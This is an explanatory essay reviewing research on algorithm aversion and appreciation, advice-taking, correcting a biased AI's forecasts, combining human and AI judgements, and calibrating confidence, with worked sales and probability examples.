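People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had 288 people predict students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles.

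How far they could move the forecasts hardly mattered. In another study, 816 online participants had different limits:

| Allowed adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Two percentiles is small compared with an average error of 17.5, so these people seem to have cared more about having some say in the forecast than about being able to correct it. If the model's forecasts had all been 10 percentiles too low, someone who could adjust them by at most two could have removed only a fifth of the bias.

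The adjustments didn't make the forecasts much better either. In a further study, 818 participants chose a method for a second round of forecasts after learning how they had done in the first. Those who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, and those who left it alone had 18.2. The difference was not significant. People who relied on their own forecasts had an average error of 24.5. Because participants chose their own method, the groups may have differed in other ways. The model was also based on data from thousands of students, so it probably had no consistent bias. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would have adjusted a biased model in the right direction.

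Letting people adjust the model's forecasts did keep them using it. Of those who could adjust the forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to rely on the model entirely in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not. Only the people who could not adjust the forecasts became significantly less satisfied after learning how large the errors were.

A user who gives up on an assistant early can't learn which way it leans. In the admissions task, the model's average error of 23 percentiles corresponds to a standard deviation of about 29 if the errors followed a bell curve. With the error limits used earlier for detecting gaps, a user could detect a constant bias from 15 forecasts only if it were about 18 percentiles or more. Detecting a 10-percentile bias would take about 51 forecasts. Participants had to decide after 15 forecasts, so even the most attentive could have learned how large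 the errors were, but usually not whether they leaned one way.

### The same advice with two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the standard advice-taking procedure in *Algorithm appreciation*. They gave everyone in an experiment the same advice, but told some participants it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The table shows the average weight of advice.

| What participants estimated | Advice from "an algorithm" | Advice from people |
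|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's position in next week's chart | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attractive someone would find a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The weight again, with advice from one other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mostly through a mailing list for the study of judgement, to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give the human advice more weight.

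Participants still gave the algorithm too little weight. In another experiment, 671 people learned that their advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. The sensible weights are about 0.5 for one person and close to 1 for the average of 314, so participants fell further short of the sensible weight with the algorithm, even though they gave it more weight than the person.

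The label contains no information about how accurate the advice is. Relying more on the advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm helped in the first photograph experiment because the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164. If the advice had been 20 pounds too low, people whose own estimates were right on average would have ended up 9 pounds too low with the algorithm label and 6 pounds too low with the human label.

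People's preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was their own judgment. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task from the 2015 studies, without showing them any past performance. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of people when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and by 66% when it was their own.

The preference for advice labeled as algorithmic also disappeared among experts. Seventy national security professionals and 301 online participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts, about Tesla's deliveries, sanctions over cyberattacks, and Brexit. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, whatever its label, and when it was labeled as algorithmic, they were less accurate than the online participants. Three events are too few to show how much discounting advice reduces experts' accuracy in general, especially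 as the advice on cyberattack sanctions gave only a 12% chance to an event that happened.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Neither did the control groups in the 2015 studies, who also preferred the model or were indifferent. Both sets of results indicate that people start out fairly favourable to algorithms, and the 2015 results show that some turn away after seeing errors.

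High expectations may contribute to that change. In the larger airline experiment, control participants expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six right. A user who expects near perfection will be disappointed even by a very good assistant. If she already knows that it misses by about four ranks, a miss of that size gives her no reason to trust it less.

Trust in an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In the 2015 study, people were more likely to bet on the model when the alternative was another participant's forecasts than when it was their own, which fits the gap between 88% and 66% in Logg and colleagues' experiment. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore people's confidence in themselves.

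Studies also measure trust differently, and an all-or-nothing choice can exaggerate a small change of opinion. Suppose a user thinks that an algorithm's typical error is 9 points and her own is 10. If the errors are independent, the best weight for the algorithm is 0.55. After seeing the algorithm make a large error, she raises her estimate of its typical error to 11, which lowers the best weight to 0.45. In an advice-taking experiment, where she can combine the two forecasts, she would rely on the algorithm slightly less, but if she had to pick one forecaster for every question, she would switch from the algorithm to herself.

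The type of task explains some of the remaining variation. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pools 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Where people see AI as more capable than humans and see no need for a personal approach, they prefer AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they prefer humans by 0.50. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting. Appreciation is also stronger when researchers measure attitudes instead of behaviour, and when each participant sees only a human or only an AI. Logg and colleagues mostly used separate groups, but when they let people choose between an algorithm and another participant as their advisor, 75% still chose the algorithm.

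Two other meta-analyses found a preference for humans overall. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) report an average preference of 0.21 standard deviations across 440 effects, and argue that this resistance to AI depends strongly on context, is changing quickly, and often results from how researchers study it. *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and Feng, 2026) combined 46 experiments on travel services and found that the preference for humans is stronger when the AI has a body or is very humanlike. The *Psychological Bulletin* review, by contrast, found more appreciation for robots than for software, so the effect of giving an AI a body probably depends on what the AI is used for.

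These averages don't show whether the preference was justified. Preferring a doctor to an unreliable chatbot counts as aversion, and preferring a biased algorithm to a careful colleague counts as appreciation.

Experiments with newer AI fit the same account of what people think before they have seen errors. Participants in Maier and colleagues' study thought chatbots were more trustworthy than human advisors, and those in Glickman and Sharot's study followed human answers more readily when the answers were labeled as AI. But when Anthis and colleagues' participants watched a generative tool fail, they lowered their bids by less than the failures justified. They could not choose a human instead, which may be why seeing errors affected them so much less than it affected people who saw the 2015 model err.

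### Doctors who disagree with a calculator

Pálfi and colleagues studied experts who did take an algorithm's advice. They asked 157 family doctors to estimate the risk of bowel cancer in 20 hypothetical patients, showed them a risk calculator's estimate for each, and let them revise their own. On average, the doctors' first estimates differed from the calculator's by 16.5 percentage points and their final ones by 6.4. The average weight of advice was 0.54, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it, but only 12% of final estimates fell about midway between the doctor's first estimate and the calculator's. The doctors ignored the calculator in 29% of cases and adopted its figure outright in 27%.

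In an earlier study with actors as patients, experienced doctors said they ignored the calculator when it contradicted them. But in the experiment, doctors gave distant advice somewhat less weight without dismissing it. When the calculator and the doctor were close, each extra point of disagreement moved the doctor's estimate by 0.78 points. When they were 50 points apart, an extra point still moved it by about 0.58, based on the fitted curve.

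Half of the doctors first read that the calculator's developers had used the records of 2.5 million patients, and that it gave a patient with cancer a higher risk than a patient without it about 90% of the time. Reading this made no significant difference to how far they moved their estimates, though the evidence for no effect only just met the researchers' own standard.

The information wouldn't have helped doctors correct a bias anyway, because it describes the calculator's discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients by risk. A calculator that reported half of every patient's true risk would rank patients in the same order as one that reported the true risks, so both would have the same 90% figure. The figure would give a doctor a reason to trust the calculator more, but she wouldn't know whether a 5% estimate should be 10%.

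Disagreements between a doctor and a calculator give some evidence of bias. Pálfi and colleagues' main analysis used the size of each disagreement regardless of its direction, so that high and low estimates wouldn't cancel out. Detecting a bias requires knowing the difference that remains after they cancel. If a doctor's estimates are above the calculator's for 16 of 20 patients, one of the two is almost certainly biased relative to the other, but she needs patient outcomes to find out which.

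### Trust and the direction of an error

Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation change how far a user moves toward an assistant's answers, but neither leads her to add 10 days to time estimates that are always 10 days too short.

Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, measured attitudes that affect how much weight people give advice. Fifty people estimated the number of coins in photographs of a glass, then saw advice and could revise their estimates. Their trust in the advice and their confidence in themselves together explained about half of the variation in how much weight they gave it. But the trust questionnaire covered only how good the advice was and how close to the truth, not whether it was too high or too low.

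Those participants also had their own bias, which the advice didn't remove. They underestimated the number of coins in all six photographs. In the last one, their estimates were 177 too low on average before they saw the advice and 113 too low afterward.

The questions in the 2015 studies have the same gap. Participants estimated how far the model's forecasts were from the truth, but not whether they were too high or too low. These experiments can't prove that people fail to notice a directional bias, since participants had little opportunity to report one.

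The city-photo experiments provide more direct evidence. After participants learned that their AI was underconfident, they trusted its predictions less, although they should have adjusted its confidence upward. But people can lose trust in a source and still correct for the direction of its error, as Birnbaum and Stegner's students did with the seller's friend. Li and Steyvers' participants also corrected for the overconfident AI instead of doubting everything it said. Both groups had information about the direction of the error that a general attitude to algorithms doesn't provide. The students knew about the friendship, and Li and Steyvers' participants had seen 50 outcomes.

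To show that people react proportionately to an algorithm's errors, an experiment would need a standard for how far their trust should fall. Researchers could record what each participant expects of a human and of an algorithm, show identical errors from both, and compare each change in belief with the change Bayes' rule implies. Someone who expected more of the algorithm could reasonably lower her opinion of it further than her opinion of the human. The 2015 studies come close to this design, but the human and the model made errors of different sizes, and the starting expectations came from a separate control group.

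The experiment would also need two algorithms with the same average error, one always 10 points too low and the other 10 points too high or too low at random. A participant who reacted well would add 10 to the biased algorithm's answers and follow it closely, and give the erratic one less weight. On Love and colleagues' plot, her line would move up for the biased algorithm and become flatter for the erratic one. If she were merely averse to algorithms that err, both lines would become flatter by the same amount.

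Glickman and Sharot's dot experiment included such a pair, but participants could respond only by setting a weight, and no fixed weight is equivalent to subtracting 25.

The standard should also cover recovery. Trust that falls in proportion to errors should rise again when the errors stop, but in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment, bets stayed low long after the AI stopped making confident mistakes.

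A user can apply part of this test to herself. When one of an assistant's estimates turns out wrong, she can write down how far off it was and whether it was too high or too low before deciding whether to keep using the assistant. If nine of ten misses are in the same direction, she should adjust the estimates. If the misses are split evenly, she has no reason to shift the estimates up or down and only has to ask whether they are still better than her own.

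## Combining corrected advice with one's own judgement

A user who knows which way an assistant's estimates are biased, and still finds them useful, usually has her own estimate as well. She has to combine the two into one answer, and doing this poorly can reduce her accuracy more than the assistant's bias does.

### Two forecasts of the same number

Suppose a shop manager and an AI both forecast the weekly sales of a product. The manager's forecasts are right on average, but they scatter around the truth with a spread (standard deviation) of 20 units. The AI's forecasts have a spread of only 10 units, but run 10 units too high. Their errors are independent, so knowing how wrong one forecast is tells you nothing about the other. If the manager gives the AI's forecast a weight of w and her own the rest, then:

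mean squared error = w² × (AI bias² + AI spread²) + (1 − w)² × manager spread²

| What the manager does | Weight on the AI | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses her own forecast | 0 | 400 |
| Uses the AI's forecast as it stands | 1 | 200 |
| Averages the two | 0.5 | 150 |
| Uses the best weight without correcting | 0.67 | 133 |
| Subtracts 10 and averages | 0.5 | 125 |
| Subtracts 10 and uses the result | 1 | 100 |
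| Subtracts 10 and uses the best weight | 0.8 | 80 |

The fourth row shows the best result the manager can get by giving the AI less weight without correcting it. Correcting the AI's forecast does better, even if she then ignores her own forecast. Giving the AI less weight reduces its bias only by adding more of her own, larger errors. At a weight of 0.67 on the AI, the combined forecast is still 6.7 units too high and also includes a third of her own error. Subtracting 10 from the AI's forecast removes the whole bias and adds no new error, so she can then give the AI more weight than before.

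The leftover bias matters more when she adds up forecasts. If she orders 25 products this way, the best down-weighting leaves the total about 167 units too high, plus a random error of about 47. Correcting the bias leaves only a random error of about 45.

She can correct for the bias without knowing it exactly. If she estimates it from n past outcomes and gives the corrected advice a weight of 0.8, her mean squared error averages 80 + 64/n. That is 144 after one outcome, which is worse than choosing a good weight and leaving the bias uncorrected, but it falls to 112 after two outcomes and 86 after ten. Correcting a smaller bias takes more outcomes to become worthwhile. If the AI ran only 3 units high, she would need about 12.

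A correct adjustment will often look wrong, though. Subtracting 10 moves the AI's forecast closer to the truth only when the forecast was more than 5 units too high, which happens 69% of the time. In the other 31% of weeks, the manager will see that she would have done better to leave the number alone, so she could easily abandon the correction if she judges it week by week.

### Two opinions on a yes-or-no question

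Probabilities combine differently. Suppose a user thinks there is a 40% chance that a supplier will deliver late, and her assistant says 90%. If she started with no reason to think either outcome more likely, and the two opinions rest on separate evidence, she should multiply their odds (or, equivalently, add their log-odds). Her 40% is odds of 2 to 3 and the assistant's 90% is 9 to 1, so the product is 6 to 1, or about 86%.

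Now suppose she applies the recalibration formula and reads the assistant's 90% as 75%. The assistant's odds become 3 to 1 and the product becomes 2 to 1, or 67%. If she would pay for a backup supplier only when a delay is at least 80% likely, the correction changes her decision.

If a user thinks an answer is 40% likely to be right and an assistant says 70%, combining the two estimates gives 61%. If the assistant is underconfident and its 70% really means 85%, correcting for this raises the combined estimate to 79%. Trusting the assistant less would instead move the user's estimate back toward 40%.

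The combined estimate also depends on the base rate. If deliveries from such suppliers are late 20% of the time, and both opinions already take this into account, she has to divide the product of their odds by the starting odds of 1 to 4, or she will count the base rate twice. That gives 8 to 1, or 89%. The answer goes up because even her 40% is double the usual rate, so both opinions are evidence for a delay.

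### When both make the same mistakes

These calculations all assume that the user's errors and the assistant's are independent, and often they aren't. If both have read the same news story about the supplier and each arrives at 75%, multiplying the odds gives 90%, which counts the story twice. When she suspects a lot of overlap, averaging the probabilities is safer. Averaging her 40% with the corrected 75% gives 58%.

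In the sales example, a correlation of 0.25 between the manager's errors and the AI's raises the lowest error she can reach by combining the two forecasts from 80 to 94. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 100, the same as the corrected AI's error alone, so her forecast adds nothing. In general, this happens once the correlation reaches the ratio of the spread of the AI's errors to the spread of hers. A user whose judgement has drifted toward her assistant's, as people's did in the face and dot experiments, is moving toward that point.

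For the same reason, a second AI is less useful than it looks. An assistant as accurate as the first, with errors that correlate with the first's at 0.9, would lower the corrected error only from 100 to 95, while the much less accurate but independent manager lowers it to 80. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) similarly reports that, in groups of models, a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one.

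People don't always supply that independent information. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which people and language models predicted how new ventures would do. No combination of a human's predictions with a model's beat the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, alone, even when that model was paired with the best human. The researchers combined predictions that people and models had made separately, so the result may not apply to people who discuss a forecast with an AI.

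Researchers can also try to make a model's errors offset human errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) lists prompts for getting a model to predict whether human forecasts will be too high or too low, and then to shift its own forecast the other way. A user who kept a record of such a model's forecasts would find this bias. If she corrected it without also correcting her own opposite bias, she would undo the benefit.

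### How people combine without a formula

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) built their account of advice on two ideas, that people discount others' opinions relative to their own (egocentric discounting) and that advisors acquire reputations. A manager who gave the AI's raw forecasts a weight of 0.39, the average weight of advice from the meta-analysis, would have a mean squared error of 179. Subtracting the bias while keeping that weight would reduce the error only to 164, whereas raising the weight to 0.67 and ignoring the bias would reduce it to 133. For a typical user of an assistant much better than she is, giving its advice too little weight is therefore a larger mistake than ignoring its bias, and correcting the bias helps little until she gives the advice more weight.

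People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. Yaniv (2012) notes that discounting reduces accuracy more when several opinions are available, because people give all the others together about the same weight whether there are two, four or eight. Someone who consults eight independent advisors, each as good as they are, should give them eight ninths of the weight. An AI assistant will explain its reasons on request, which ought to help people weigh its advice, but in the experiments on explanation length, longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling which answers were right.

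Discounting advice may also be a sensible habit that counts against people in laboratory experiments. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants bring habits from everyday life, where trusting too much can have very bad consequences, and that experiments test only a narrow part of the problem those habits solve. This is a fair defence of caution toward an unknown advisor, but a weaker one when the user has logged the assistant's past accuracy, at least for the kind of question the log covers.

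People also discount advice by varying amounts. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people revising an estimate tend either to choose one of the two figures or to average them. Using a model based on the probability of spotting the better source, the difference in accuracy, and how redundant the two sources are, they found that averaging was usually the better strategy. In the sales example, a manager choosing each week between her own forecast and the corrected AI forecast would have to pick the better source 92% of the time to match the plain average. If her spread were 15 units instead of 20, averaging would beat choosing even if she always picked the AI.

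People seem to have trouble combining estimates when one of them is their own. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate but averaged when they combined other people's estimates, even though they got the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases.

Harvey and Harries (2004) found that people combined forecasts from more knowledgeable advisors less well if they had first made their own forecast of the same outcome. In a second experiment, participants gave extra weight to their own forecasts, even when these were unlabelled, and to other people's forecasts that the researchers had falsely labelled as the participants' own. Harvey and Harries conclude that people who combine forecasts from more knowledgeable advisors should consider not making their own.

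That conflicts with the usual advice to write down an answer before consulting an assistant. The sales example shows when each approach is right. Combining the manager's own forecast with the corrected AI forecast improves accuracy if hers gets less than 40% of the weight, and reduces it above that. If she can't keep her forecast's influence below 40%, she is better off without it. She can keep the benefits of writing it down, including a check on her own drift, by calculating the weighted figure on paper as if both forecasts came from strangers.

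In *Combining forecasts*, Fischer and Harvey (1999) told participants the outcome after each combined forecast, and the participants learned to weight the separate forecasts appropriately. They still did not significantly beat a simple average, because their judgements also contained random error. If the manager aims for a weight of 0.8, but her actual weight varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.3, her mean squared error rises from 80 to 125, the same as she would get by averaging.

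Fischer and Harvey found two ways to outperform the average of the forecasts. One was to replace each person with a statistical model of that person's own judgements, which applies the same weights every time. The other was to let people combine the forecasts themselves while seeing each forecaster's mean absolute percentage error, updated every period.

However, an advisor's record of accuracy doesn't show whether other advisors make the same errors. *An Experimental Examination of Subjective Forecast Combination* (Maines, 1996) reports two experiments in which people combined financial analysts' forecasts. On average, the combined forecasts reflected each analyst's past accuracy but not the correlation between the analysts' errors. Some participants used this correlation correctly, while others used it wrongly or said they didn't know how to use it. Many also made conservative forecasts,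 partly because they believed that analysts are usually too optimistic.

### Adjusting forecasts at work

Companies have done a version of this task for decades. Software forecasts demand for each product, and planners adjust the forecast when they know something the software doesn't, such as an upcoming promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of them, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

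An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives the details for three manufacturers and a retailer. The table shows median errors as a percentage of actual sales.

| Adjustment | Error before | Error after | In the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20% | 18% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 21% | 16% | 28% |
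| Retailer, upward | 21% | 43% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 25% | 21% | 21% |

The forecasts that the retailer's planners raised had a median error of zero before the adjustment and were typically 39% too high afterwards. Larger upward adjustments were more often in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 74% of the larger half went the right way, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For the retailer, the figures were 61% and 36%, so its planners did worse than chance on small upward changes.

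Fildes and colleagues take a large adjustment as a sign that the planner had reliable information, and a small one as a sign that she was hedging or tinkering. They blame the upward errors on optimism. Similarly, the students in the used-car experiment corrected less for bias when it favoured their own side. Mistiming real events doesn't fully explain the planners' errors. When the manufacturers' planners adjusted a forecast in the wrong direction and then raised the forecast for the next period, they were wrong again 43% of the time.

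Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, list other reasons for adjusting, such as targets set by senior managers, mistaking noise for a pattern, and wanting to feel ownership of a forecast from a system that planners see as a black box. People in the experiments on algorithm aversion wanted the same thing when they asked for as little as two percentiles of control. Petropoulos and colleagues also propose a simple score for any adjustment:

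score = (adjusted forecast − original forecast) / (outcome − original forecast)

A score of 1 is a perfect adjustment, a negative score means the adjustment went in the wrong direction, and any score between 0 and 2 improves the forecast. Adjusting too little in the right direction therefore always helps, but adjusting by more than twice the right amount does harm. So a user who is sure which way an assistant errs, but unsure by how much, should correct by less than her best guess.

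Users of AI assistants can subtract a bias found in the log from every answer in the same way, without using judgement. Changing a particular answer is worthwhile when the user can name a fact the assistant didn't have. If she can't, and the change is small, the answer is probably better left alone, judging by the planners' record. This is hard to stick to. Fildes and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept adjusting even though a display showed them that they were losing accuracy and money.

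### Correcting by formula, and when to average instead

The econometrician Henri Theil separated two kinds of systematic error in forecasts. Mean bias is a constant lean, like the AI's extra 10 units. Regression bias is a failure to follow the outcomes up and down, so that forecasts are, for example, too high when sales are low and too low when sales are high. Both can be corrected by fitting a line to past results:

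corrected forecast = a + b × original forecast

Correcting the mean bias in the sales example requires a = −10 and b = 1. Another AI might forecast 20 units in quiet weeks, when the shop sells 10, and 50 in busy weeks, when it sells 70. If the two kinds of week are equally common, its forecasts are 5 units too low on average, but adding 5 to each would make the quiet-week forecasts worse. The line with a = −30 and b = 2 corrects both forecasts. The recalibration formula makes the same kind of correction to stated confidence.

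How much error such a line can remove varies widely. Fildes and colleagues tested whether the size of a final forecast predicted its error. For upward-adjusted forecasts in one of the retailer's product groups, size explained 45% of the variation in the errors. For the pharmaceutical manufacturer's upward-adjusted forecasts, it explained only 2.5%, so a formula based on size could correct almost none of the error.

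Goodwin, whose work on statistical correction appeared earlier, has put the choice to forecasters as a question: correct or combine? In the sales example the manager should do both, but if she had to choose, correcting would win (100 against 150). Averaging the uncorrected forecasts does better than correcting the AI and relying on it alone when:

AI bias² + user spread² < 3 × AI spread²

A user who is about as accurate as the AI should average the AI's estimate with their own before trying to correct a small bias. If both had independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 units and the AI also ran 3 units high, correcting the bias alone would leave a mean squared error of 225, while averaging alone would leave about 115.

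Averaging also needs no record of past errors. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 publications and concluded that combining forecasts improves accuracy, and that simple methods often do about as well as complex ones. In a competition covering 1,001 economic time series, a simple average did better than a weighted one. Studies in the review found that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly, so a user who finds that her errors overlap with the assistant's still shouldn't fine-tune the weights from a short log.

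Weights estimated from a short log are unreliable. If the manager and the corrected AI were equally accurate and she estimated the weights from ten outcomes, her mean squared error would be about 9% higher than with a plain average. But if the spread of her errors were twice the AI's, the estimated weights would give a mean squared error of about 86, against 125 for the plain average. Weighting is worthwhile when the log shows a large difference in accuracy. Otherwise, a plain average is safer.

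A plain average is also safer just after an update. Suppose a new version of the AI no longer overestimates, but the manager keeps subtracting 10 and giving the result a weight of 0.8. Her error is 144, compared with 125 for a plain average with no correction. She can average until the new version has a track record.

She shouldn't combine the figures by feel. *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts* found, across 68 monthly series, that averaging was far better than unsystematic judgemental combination. Harvey (2005), in *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*, gives the same advice and adds that people who do adjust forecasts should record how their adjustments turn out.

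### A sound assistant and an overconfident one

Most of this evidence predates chatbots. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested how people forecast with a language model that has a built-in bias. In November 2023, 991 people forecast the end-of-year values of six quantities, with an assistant they could question as they went. One group used GPT-4-Turbo with instructions based on the habits of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Another used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used a much weaker model that refused to give forecasts.

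The researchers asked the two forecasting assistants for direct answers, and the overconfident one gave answers that were too high on all six questions. The table compares the assistants' answers with the average errors of the people in each group. People's errors are in units of the control group's standard deviation.

| Question | Sound assistant's answer | Overconfident assistant's answer | People's error: control | People's error: sound | People's error: overconfident |
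|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 6% low | 13% high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% high | 471% high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's network hash rate | 49% low | 57% high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 4% low | 46% high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers in a month | 55% low | 322% high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
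| Roubles to the dollar | 15% low | 70% high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Averaged over the six questions, errors were 24% lower than the control group's with the sound assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one, but the difference between the two assistants was not significant. The question about bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, had a large effect on this result. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with bitcoin's price, and the overconfident group's median forecast was five orders of magnitude higher than the other groups', which happened to put it much nearer the truth. In an unplanned analysis without that question, the sound assistant cut errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

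We can't tell from this experiment whether participants recognised the assistant's bias, because they didn't record a forecast before consulting it, saw no outcomes, and weren't told it was biased. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model helped people think. A simpler possibility is that many participants didn't know even the rough size of these quantities. An answer that is 46% too high is very good advice for someone who might be wrong by a factor of ten, just as the raw AI forecast was better than the manager's own. On the rouble question, where the assistant's answer was 70% too high and a rough figure was easier to find, the group with the overconfident assistant did worse than the control group.

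The researchers also scored each group's joint forecast, using the group's medians. Without the hash-rate question, the error was 0.28 for the overconfident group, 0.15 for the control group and 0.11 for the sound group. So an assistant that helped its users individually may have made their joint forecast worse. A shared bias would have this effect, because it remains when forecasts are combined, while people's separate errors cancel. The evidence is fragile, because the overconfident group had the best score when the hash-rate question was included.

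### Forecasting bots and professionals

AI forecasters have improved greatly since then. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus with the ten best AI bots. The professionals' lead was 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025 and far too small to be significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

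The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares steadily improving AI with human forecasts from 2024. The institute acknowledges this and has planned a new round with superforecasters. Wilson's comparison avoids this problem because it used professionals forecasting this year, and it also supports the institute's finding.

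These results suggest that a professional forecaster should give the bots' forecast a weight of about 0.5. Averaging it with her own would halve the mean squared error if their errors were independent, but would cut it by only a tenth if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. For nearly everyone else, a good forecasting system should get most of the weight. Not every system is good, though. A team of all 274 bots in Wilson's comparison trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weaker forecasters to the best ten did far more harm than good.

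### Knowing how good one's own judgement is

Every weight in this section depends on the user's accuracy as well as the assistant's. If the shop manager believed her spread was 10 units when it was 20, she would give the corrected AI a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.8, and her error would be 125 instead of 80. Even if she knew everything about the AI's bias, she could lose most of the benefit by misjudging her own accuracy.

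Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to look at 160 photographs and state the probability that the person in each was over 21. Two thirds of the participants saw an AI's probability for half the photographs. The AI did better than about 94% of people working alone. Participants got no feedback, but they knew that the AI was well calibrated, and that it was better than the average person but worse than the best.

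The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%, but 68% of the people who had it did worse than if they had simply followed its advice. When working alone, about 80% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

An error of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose a participant is 80% sure that someone is under 21, and a calibrated AI says there is a 75% chance that the person is over 21. Multiplying the odds gives a 43% chance of "over", so she sticks with her answer. If she is right only 69% of the time when she is 80% sure, the chance is 57% and she should switch.

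Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more, a fifth of the average gain. People who had low ability and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. Overconfident people lost out mainly on photographs the AI got right, and less confident people on those it got wrong. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker participants by 34%, and would have narrowed it by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated.

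They measured people's calibration but didn't change it, so some other quality of well-calibrated people, such as care, might explain part of the benefit. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to improve calibration in *Are You Really Sure?*. They first tested three exercises on people predicting incomes without an AI. Thinking of reasons for the opposite answer and getting feedback on one's calibration both brought confidence closer to accuracy, but treating each prediction as a bet did not clearly do so. People found thinking of opposing reasons more demanding and liked it less.

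In another study with an AI, people who had done an exercise to calibrate their confidence rejected the AI's right answers less often and performed better than people who had not. However, they followed its wrong answers no less often. This is roughly what one would expect if calibration mostly makes overconfident people less sure of themselves. They become more willing to accept advice in general, which helps when the AI is better than they are, but they need to know the AI's record, not just their own limits, to tell which of its answers are wrong.

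If a user's log already scores her own first answers, she can also record how sure she was of each one. She can then use the same formula that corrects the assistant's 90% to 75% to correct her own 80%.

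## Adjusting the assistant instead of the user

A company that deploys an assistant can correct the assistant's confidence scores before users see them. A casual user may need years to learn that the assistant is right only 85% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, but the company can fit the recalibration formula to thousands of logged answers and display 85%. The company can also display more confidence than the assistant's record supports, to offset people's habit of giving advice too little weight, or vary the displayed confidence according to how much each user trusts the assistant. Alternatively, it can leave the scores alone and show users the assistant's record of accuracy.

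If the company changes the scores, it has to tell users. A user who has learned that the hypothetical assistant's "90%" means 75% will keep correcting by the same proportion, so if the display switches to 75% without warning, she will read that as about 63%.

### Calibrating the scores

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people got about 26% right.

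The researchers called the AI's confidence calibrated when it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one (eight puzzles), and miscalibrated when it was the other way round (seven puzzles). For both ratios in the table, a value above 1 means people made the mistake more often than they avoided it.

| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
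| Rejecting right advice after a wrong first answer | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Accepting wrong advice after a right first answer | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Most of the damage came from right answers that the assistant gave with low confidence, which people usually rejected. Confident wrong answers misled some people who had been right, but few people had been right to begin with.

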